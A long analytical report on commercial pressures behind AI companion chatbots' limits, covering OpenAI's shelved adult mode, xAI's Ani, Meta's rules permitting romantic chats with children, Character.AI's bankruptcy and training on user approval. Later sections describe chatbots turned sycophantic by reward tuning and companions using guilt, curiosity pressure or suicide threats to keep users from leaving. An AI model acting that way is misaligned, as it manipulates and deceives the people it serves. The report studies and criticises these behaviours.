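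In many of the governance posts, users were trying to work out what the rules were. One user reported having had sex with a companion the month before and now being unable to kiss her neck. Others asked whether a paid tier would restore the intimacy they had lost, and were often disappointed after paying. Users also asked each other for alternatives, and mostly recommended apps for their looser moderation and greater erotic freedom. Several gave up on a particular app, though not on AI romance, after failing to understand its rules or reach its staff. Replika users made this complaint especially often.

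This suggests that a strict company loses some customers to more permissive competitors, as the commercial explanation requires, but it doesn't show how many. About 91% of the 2,817 people in the sample posted only once, so the researchers could not follow anyone from a complaint to a cancelled subscription. The data also leave out people who never posted, whether they were content or cancelled.

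Attachment also makes leaving harder. Chang and colleagues found that even people who believed their companion was harming them were generally reluctant to delete it. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that during recruitment for its 17 interviews, some candidates asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined. Users this attached may keep paying after a restriction that angers them, because a rival can offer looser rules but not the same companion. A company that tightens its rules may therefore lose fewer existing users than the complaints suggest, while losing potential customers who compare apps before choosing one.

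In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a post was about governance rose by 36% each year, enough to raise a 20% share of posts to about 25% in one year. Part of this growth may reflect better chatbots instead of stricter rules, because posts about strange or unwanted chatbot behaviour became much rarer over the same period, and a fall in one topic's share raises the combined share of the others. Five forums, all devoted to Replika or Character.AI, supplied 93.6% of the posts, so the trend is weak evidence about people who use ChatGPT for romance.

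Not every user wanted looser rules. Many complained that their companions made unsolicited sexual advances or abruptly became explicit, and a few worried that the apps could expose children to explicit content. A company trying to please paying customers would have reason to restrict these advances while still allowing sexual content that users ask for, which a single filter can't easily do.

Users could also be wrong about why a chatbot had changed. They often blamed shorter or less warm replies on censorship, but a new model can be terser without any change in policy. Outsiders who use these complaints to date a rule change may therefore mistake a new model for a new policy.

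### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI had begun to loosen its written rules before it promised a new product. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, reports that the company had previously prohibited all sexual content, but revised its Model Spec in February 2025 so that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Fortune (2025) reported that the new text permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts and that OpenAI presented the change as a move away from "AI paternalism". OpenAI also said it would no longer publish a blog post for every update to the Model Spec, so anyone looking for similar changes in future would have to compare versions.

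In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health and had since mitigated the serious problems, and he cited the principle of treating adult users like adults. After criticism, he defended the plan as a way to "allow more user freedom", according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. None of these reasons is financial. Ji, one of the experts Fortune interviewed, thought such a public announcement was meant to show users who wanted the feature that OpenAI was listening. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference.

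Some users had already noticed a gap between the written rules and the product. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, complained that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content again, despite Altman's promise. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its company's plans, but the model could have been stricter than the policy because OpenAI still had to train its models to follow the looser Model Spec.

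That training proved difficult. OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, reports that engineers struggled to get reliable explicit writing from models trained to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's age-prediction system, meant to keep minors out, misclassified about one user in ten.

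The objections came from several directions:

- **Advisers** warned that explicit chats could create unhealthy attachments with serious effects on mental health. One said ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach". At least eight lawsuits already accused the company of contributing to users' deaths.
- **Staff** questioned how the feature served OpenAI's mission of developing artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity.
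- **Investors** asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people familiar with the matter.

OpenAI's own explanation was that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement five months earlier that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. OpenAI may have learned something in the meantime, or it may have announced the product too early.

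A rough calculation shows why investors could think the upside was small. If the adult mode had brought in a million extra subscribers at $20 a month, they would have paid $240 million a year, or 0.6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $40 billion. If business customers supply half of that revenue, losing 1.2% of business revenue to a scandal would cancel the gain. With five million extra subscribers, the gain would be $1.2 billion a year, and OpenAI could lose 6% of its business revenue before it was worse off. OpenAI has not published a forecast of demand, so outsiders can't tell which case is more realistic.

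The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The reporting establishes that some investors objected, but not that their view mattered more than the technical failures or the advisers' warnings, which were also reasons to drop the adult mode. In the same week, OpenAI also discontinued Sora, its video generator, and said it would move resources to robotics and software agents. It might have dropped the adult mode to free up computing power and engineers even if no investor had objected.

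One document does state a commercial motive for limiting OpenAI's models, though not for this decision. The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, about two weeks after Altman's announcement, lists protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March 2026 on the day the Financial Times reported that the adult mode was on hold, includes a commitment to shape replies for users' benefit and not for revenue. The two statements are compatible, because a model can answer each question without trying to earn money from it while managers decide on commercial grounds which kinds of conversation the product will offer.

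In September 2026, OpenAI had still not set a launch date for an adult version of ChatGPT, and the chatbot's existing restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens by then, but that was not enough for the adult version to go ahead. The limits also affected customers outside ChatGPT. Novelcrafter, which makes a writing tool, tested models in June 2026 and found GPT-5.5 surprisingly open to other adult material but blocked on "any kind of sexual content" (*NSFW Model Testing Details*).

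OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five core values, including harm minimisation and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. He also noted that it still leaves people free to make choices the model considers foolish, once the model has warned them. OpenAI similarly promises to maximise users' control over how they use its tools in the usage policy that took effect in November. The company still uses the language of adult freedom, but it is withholding the product that Altman used to illustrate it.

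### xAI's companions and paid settings

xAI went further in practice. In July 2025 it added companions to the Grok app, the best known of them Ani, an animated young woman in a short black dress who acts as the user's devoted girlfriend. At launch it offered them to subscribers of SuperGrok, a plan that cost $30 a month. Users found that Ani kept an affection score, which rose as they talked to her and unlocked flirtier behaviour and more revealing clothes. In August the company gave paying users a "Spicy" setting for generating sexualised images and video.

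The design connects sexual content to income in two ways. Users had to pay to meet Ani, and then had to keep talking to her to loosen her limits. If xAI had restricted sexual content only for safety, it would have been strange to lift the restriction in return for a high affection score, which measures time spent and not the user's age or state of mind. However, affection scores are common in dating games, and the designers may simply have wanted the character to be fun. SpaceX's stated aim of giving users flexibility and control explains why the company offered permissive modes, but not why it charged for them. The cost of running the characters might explain the charge, since animation and voice need more computing power than text.

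In January 2026, xAI also restricted a riskier feature by limiting image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. It was responding to users of X who had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, which Grok had often done in public replies. X said that payment would help it hold abusers accountable. A payment card does make an account easier to trace, but free users could still edit images in the separate Grok app, where the same concern applied. The British government objected that xAI had turned an unlawful feature into a premium service.

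Within days xAI announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. By then regulators in several countries had opened inquiries or threatened action. xAI had kept the feature for paying customers only while the outcry was manageable. This public sequence of events fits a simple weighing of revenue against legal risk, but that motive is an inference. Engineers may also have needed those days to build a filter that worked.

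Grok's text may also have become more restrained. Novelcrafter's tests in June 2026 found that Grok 4.3, unlike earlier versions, avoided going into adult topics and gave short summaries instead of scenes. SpaceX was selling its shares to the public that year and may have toned Grok down for investors. But the testers also found the prose much poorer in general, so the apparent restraint could be a result of weaker writing. They used the model through a writing tool, so their results are weak evidence about Ani. It is unclear whether xAI still offers the companion mode. If the company withdrew it without giving a reason, low use or high running costs would be as plausible an explanation as legal caution.

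Competition from xAI cannot have started OpenAI's change in policy, because OpenAI had loosened the Model Spec five months before xAI's Ani existed. It may have influenced when Altman announced erotica as a product, which was three months after Ani's debut. Anthropic faced the same rival but kept its ban on erotic chats when it revised its usage policy in September 2025, as would be expected of a company that relies on business customers.

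## Did the pursuit of engagement weaken protections for minors?

OpenAI shelved its adult mode while it was still struggling to tell adults from minors. Meta had to decide in 2024 how much romance to allow in chatbots that minors could use. Meta offers these chatbots inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns most of its money from advertising, so it gains when people stay longer. It is the best-documented case because Reuters reviewed its internal rules and a lawsuit forced it to hand over staff messages. Character.AI is a useful comparison because it ended open-ended chat with its characters for everyone under 18.

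### What Meta's standards allowed

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined which replies employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Reuters published its findings about the document on August 14, 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters report as carried by Global News.

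The standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They also allowed it to tell children that they were physically attractive, and one acceptable example involved an eight-year-old. They forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards described acceptable replies rather than ideal ones, but a contractor who followed them had no reason to mark down a romantic reply to a child, so training would not have taught the model to avoid one.

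After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about. It declined to release the new version, so outsiders can't check what replaced the deleted text.

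These passages look more like a deliberate rule than a mistake. They contrast acceptable examples with an unacceptable one and specify an age, so whoever wrote them had thought about where the limit should be. Mistakes are still possible, since an executive who approves a 200-page document may not read every example.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. Sexual role-play with teenagers went beyond what Meta said its policies allowed, so weak enforcement probably contributed to this behaviour along with permissive rules.

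Other parts of the standards make it less clear that Meta loosened its rules to keep children talking. The standards also let the chatbot write a racist argument on request, or make false claims about a public figure if it added a disclaimer. Neither permission would obviously increase engagement, so Meta may have just preferred permissive rules. But it did forbid the chatbot to give definitive legal, medical or financial advice, so it seems to have been more careful about familiar legal risks than about romantic conversations with children.

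By the end of August 2025, Meta had announced interim limits on its chatbots. They would no longer discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, who would have access only to characters focused on education and creativity (The Decoder, 2025). Another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Her admission is hard to reconcile with Stone's account that the policies were sound and only the examples were wrong.

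### What the internal messages show about motive

*Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025) cites a separate Reuters investigation, which found that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible. Most companies want engaging products, so this doesn't show that he accepted weaker protection for children to achieve it. Better evidence would show which protections his staff proposed and why managers turned them down.

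Some of that evidence comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico filed against Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social media platforms. In November 2025 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won access to records about chatbots. Meta had objected that producing them was "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). In January 2026, a court filing made public emails and messages between Meta employees. Reuters reported that they showed Zuckerberg approving minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

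The messages, mostly from early 2024, concern several different protections, and Zuckerberg did not oppose all of them:

| Protection under discussion | Safety staff's view | Zuckerberg's reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping adults from creating romantic characters under 18 | In favour | In favour, according to Meta |
| Blocking sexually explicit chats with minors | Warned that the companions could become sexual | In favour for younger teenagers |
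| Stricter limits on companions in general | In favour | Wanted looser limits than staff proposed |
| Letting parents turn the chatbots off | In favour | Against, according to an employee |

The dispute over adults creating underage characters began in January 2024, when Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, also wanted to block it because she thought it sexualised minors. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, repeated these messages from the Guardian's coverage. The messages concern what adults could create, not whether a teenager could have a romantic chatbot.

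The evidence on the general limits is a summary of a February 2024 meeting. According to the business news site Storyboard18, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to emphasise "choice and non-censorship" and to restrict companions less than the safety teams proposed. The site notes that he wrote none of the disclosed messages. The evidence on parental controls is even less direct. In a March 2024 exchange quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, an employee recalled that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, saying that it was Zuckerberg's decision. This account of his decision is second-hand and doesn't include his reasons.

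Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He added that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage characters for romance. The meeting summary supports him on explicit chats with younger teenagers. But neither of his points explains why Meta rejected parental controls.

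That rejection is the best sign in the messages that growth mattered. Letting parents turn a chatbot off would have reduced use whenever a parent did so. It would also have given families more choice, so a belief in free choice does not easily explain the rejection, though it could explain why Meta allowed romantic conversations. Meta may have had other reasons, such as protecting teenagers' privacy from their parents or launching sooner with fewer features. Shortly before the messages became public, Meta changed its position and announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

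Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, warned in an email that sexualised conversations could become the main way teenagers used the companions and could provoke a public backlash. If he was right, a strict limit would have removed that use, so managers had reason to expect that protecting teenagers would reduce engagement. But his warning was a prediction, and the reported messages include no estimate of how much a stricter rule would have reduced use.

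Meta also received an objection from Senator Markey, who asked the company in 2023 to keep minors off its chatbots and complained in a later letter that it had disregarded his request. Meta's leaders therefore knew about the objection when they made these decisions, although they may not have found it convincing.

### Where the New Mexico case stands

In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The jurors decided that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation, as Huamani and Schuettler reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). In August, after the second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, for a total of $942 million. The second sum will go to a teen mental health fund, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay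 $567M in New Mexico*.

The judge also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, and warnings on the platforms. Huamani and Schuettler noted that these measures cover only children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company agreed later that month to major changes to how minors can use Instagram and Facebook.

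The verdict is weak evidence about Meta's chatbots because the jury's reported findings concern its social media platforms, and the state did not gain access to the chatbot records until the case was two years old. No court has found that Meta loosened its chatbots' limits to increase engagement.

The judge chose not to restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations because other social media companies use them too, and restricting only Meta would harm its ability to compete. A company can make the same argument for keeping a chatbot permissive.

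### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and role-play with them. Dupré (2026) recounts in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that its founders openly said users should decide for themselves what the service was for. Many users were children and teenagers, and some formed romantic or sexual relationships with the characters.

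In late 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, accusing it of sexually and emotionally abusing him. A Texas complaint that December also named the company's founders and Google, and several more families sued in 2025. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. It settled the families' lawsuits in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount.

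The company therefore took about a year to act after the first of these lawsuits. After the change, Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued it in May, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*.

The change affected about a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general counted 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors among more than 21 million. The count includes only accounts whose owners declared themselves under 18. Minors who gave a false birth date are missing from it, and could have kept chatting unless the company identified them in some other way. The count also doesn't measure how much time minors spent on the service. If they chatted more than adults did,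 they accounted for more than a tenth of its use.

### What the limit cost Character.AI

Character.AI has not published figures that isolate the limit's effect on its revenue or use. But the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and a declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, gives a rough idea of the revenue at stake. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of the declaration, reports that monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million from all sources and $2.8 million from subscriptions. At $9.99 a month each, that is about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of 20 million monthly users. This is far below 5%, the share that would have earned the company $120 million a year.

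Computing power alone cost Character.AI $10 million a month in 2025, almost twice its best monthly revenue. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, ending all service to them would have reduced revenue by at most about $530,000 a month and computing costs by up to $1 million. The real saving would have been smaller, because some of the computing bill probably paid for developing models and teenagers could still use other features. Even so, Character.AI seems to have given up little income, and may even have reduced its losses. Its decision to restrict teenagers' access is therefore weak evidence that it was willing to sacrifice money for safety.

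If minors were unprofitable, Character.AI's slowness to act needs another explanation. The company may have wanted to keep a large and active user base because that helps a startup raise money or find a buyer, even if it loses money on each user. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it had little revenue. The company may also have hoped that milder measures would satisfy the courts and regulators. Without internal records like Meta's, both explanations are guesses.

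Computing costs fell after the change, to about $7 million a month from January to August 2026. But Adams attributed the company's lower spending to cheaper chips, a switch to openly available models and a smaller staff, so the effect of losing teenage users can't be isolated. Any change in revenue is equally hard to interpret, because the company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

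The limit on minors is also a poor explanation for the bankruptcy. As of August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, many times the $530,000 in the calculation above. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the filings show legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy therefore gives other companies little reason to avoid protecting minors.

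A new owner could drop the limit. Smirks and Pangs, a company newly formed by an investment firm, won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, and the buyer has promised to maintain safety standards. Excluding those accounts does not by itself stop a buyer from letting new teenage users chat. A court hearing on the sale is due on December 7 and 8, 2026. The states warned in October that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

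### How far the two cases can be generalised

Meta and Character.AI both tightened their rules under outside pressure. New knowledge of the danger is a poor explanation for Meta's change, because its safety staff had objected in writing a year and a half before Reuters asked its questions. Publicity changed the likely consequences of keeping the rule more than it changed what Meta knew. For Character.AI, the lawsuits brought both new information and new costs, so the timing of its change fits either explanation.

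The two companies are also unusual because they faced lawsuits. A company that accepted its safety staff's proposals would be less likely to be sued, and its emails would probably stay private. The available records therefore overrepresent companies where something went wrong. In Meta's case, New Mexico's lawyers also chose which messages to put in their filing and had no reason to describe meetings where managers agreed to a costly protection.

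OpenAI's separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers excludes romance, but this example doesn't correct the bias toward companies that have been sued, because OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' deaths when it launched that version. A fair estimate for the industry would need records of the protections that staff proposed, both accepted and rejected, from companies chosen whether or not they had been sued. A regulator with the power to demand documents could collect these records.

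## Does training on user approval weaken a chatbot's limits?

Several departments at Meta approved a written rule that allowed romantic replies to children. A chatbot's limits can also weaken without any change to the written rules, because companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and users sometimes prefer replies that break the rules.

### From a heart emoji to a friendlier chatbot

Training on user approval starts with signals such as a thumbs-up, a request for a different answer or a return visit the next day. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe each step for Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to whether people kept using the product, so they chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but new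 users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. If a user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoyed the assistant may have given more hearts.

The team then built a reward model, a separate model that scores the chatbot's replies. They trained it on a million replies from real conversations, a tenth of which had hearts, to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a heart. In the final stage, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.

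Training on user approval can discourage refusals without anyone editing a rule about them. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores even to some justified ones. The researchers tried to filter out such examples, saw little improvement, and relied on the safety score to counteract the bias.

They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight hearts had in training, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

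| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell in both versions trained on users' heart reactions. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, the training unintentionally taught the chatbot to say goodbye more often, sometimes when the user had only said hello. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which works against a company that earns money from long chats.

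### When the pleasing reply wins

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped seeing their friends because it understands them better. One possible reply agrees that the friends aren't worth the trouble. It scores 0.4 on the company's policy and 0.9 on user approval. The other is kind but sets a limit, saying that a chatbot can't replace friends, and scores 0.9 on policy and 0.5 on approval. If approval has weight *w* and policy has the remaining 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

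- agreeing reply: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*
- limiting reply: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

The agreeing reply scores higher than the limiting reply when *w*, the weight on user approval, is above about 0.56 (0.9*w* > 0.5). At a weight of 0.5, the limiting reply scores 0.70 and the agreeing reply 0.65. At 0.6, the limiting reply scores 0.66 and the agreeing reply 0.70. The policy and the scores under it are the same in both cases.

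More generally, the pleasing reply scores higher overall once *w* exceeds the policy gap divided by the sum of the policy gap and the approval gap. Here that threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. If the pleasing reply is only a little too flattering and scores 0.8 on policy, the policy gap shrinks to 0.1 and the threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2. A weight too small to make a chatbot encourage isolation could still make it flatter people. Training on approval is likely to weaken limits first where a violation is a matter of degree, as with reassurance or affection, and last where the policy score drops sharply, as with sexual content involving minors.

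These scores are invented, but the weights are realistic. In Meta's most aggressive version, hearts accounted for 0.3 of the total weight of 1.3, or 23%. That weight would change the outcome for the flattering reply but not for the one about friends. The comparison is loose because Meta's team applied each score to different prompts.

### Training for longer conversations

Some companies have optimised for engagement itself. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a reward model on users' past behaviour, had the chatbot write several candidate replies and showed the user the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users stayed.

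In the simplest version of this method, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure, even if it was a gracious goodbye. A reply like "before you go, there's something I want to tell you" counted as a success whenever the user asked what it was. A company could train a chatbot to try to keep users from leaving this way, even if nobody asked for that behaviour.

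*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort at Meta, whose chief executive had asked for engaging chatbots. The team built 15 versions of the model behind the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, they tested eight versions in seven-day A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or the new version. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 19.4% among people who used the characters.

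The same team found that users' reactions were too easy for a model to exploit when it was trained on them directly. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery was common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learned to flatter. The researchers relied mainly on trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging, and used predictions of user behaviour only to help select training examples.

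Over the 15 versions, mistaken refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. This may be an improvement, since needless refusals and lectures don't help users. But whether it is depends on which refusals Meta counts as mistaken, and its content standards in those years accepted romantic replies to minors.

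### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind began on April 24 and 25, 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy before, during and after the update.

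OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, this would be like raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.6 without noticing.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the model's sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Asking users whether they like a model doesn't show whether they like it for a bad reason. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

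Late on April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers are good, and to announce even subtle changes.

This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. Because several changes went out together, nobody can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The account also doesn't show that OpenAI added the ratings to increase revenue. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that only wanted better answers would also have reason to use the ratings.

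### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o was still popular after the rollback. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only subscribers regained access, and that some of them had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) later said these customers preferred the model's warmth and needed more time to move creative work to a newer one.

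Subscribers could therefore reverse a product decision in a day, though this was an easy concession, since OpenAI only had to keep running a model it already had. OpenAI says their feedback also directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But the company also limited how far it accommodated attached users. In October 2025, an update to its default model improved the score on a deliberately difficult test of emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

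OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were rebelling, partly because the newer model seemed cold, and TechRadar described renewed anger and talk of cancelling. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the removal affected about 800,000 people, nearly all of them subscribers. At $20 a month each, they would pay about $192 million a year. OpenAI was willing to risk some of that income once most customers had switched to other models.

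The protest is good evidence that attached customers resist changes, but weaker evidence that they want fewer limits. Many asked for a tone they liked, and they were defending a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms, so a companion app could keep offering the model's personality.

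### Companions that resist a goodbye

The clearest measurements for companion chatbots concern what happens when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. Two coders marked which of the 200 replies collected from each app used guilt, curiosity, pressure or similar tactics to keep the user there.

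| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads at the time | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The study's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and falls to 31% when Flourish is included. The contrast between Flourish and the other five apps fits a commercial explanation, but it rests on a single app, and the differences among the other five don't match their sources of income. Chai carried ads and had published a method for prolonging conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, but training a chatbot for engagement doesn't seem to automatically make it pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

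To test these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave whenever they wanted. Those who got the neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. Those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.60 and stayed 98 seconds. The other four lines had smaller effects. The study's claim of up to 14 times more engagement therefore amounts to about three extra messages.

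Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" line, while anger led people to send more messages in response to all five lines. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of participants who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, curiosity had the same effect whether people had chatted for 5 or 15 minutes.

The audit and the experiment both have limitations. In the audit, a simulated user said goodbye after only a few messages, and on several apps the researchers picked popular characters, some of which users may have written to be possessive. Real users don't always say goodbye, and only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three other datasets contained a farewell. The experiment tested paid strangers in a single session, so it can't show whether a manipulative goodbye brings people back the next day or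 keeps them subscribed for another month.

### Accounts from 16 young adults

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, ten of whom still were. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Participants had used companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

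Participants said their companions often claimed to need them and kept asking follow-up questions. When one man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. A woman on Character.AI said her companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave him, though another user had based that character on a mentally ill man from a novel. Some replies were healthier. When one woman said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion encouraged her but added that she would always have it.

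A woman who used the app BIMOBIMO described the most direct link to money. Her companion would block her during arguments. Trying to win him back quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. This is one person's account, and the app may have charged for messages during arguments only because it charged for every kind of message.

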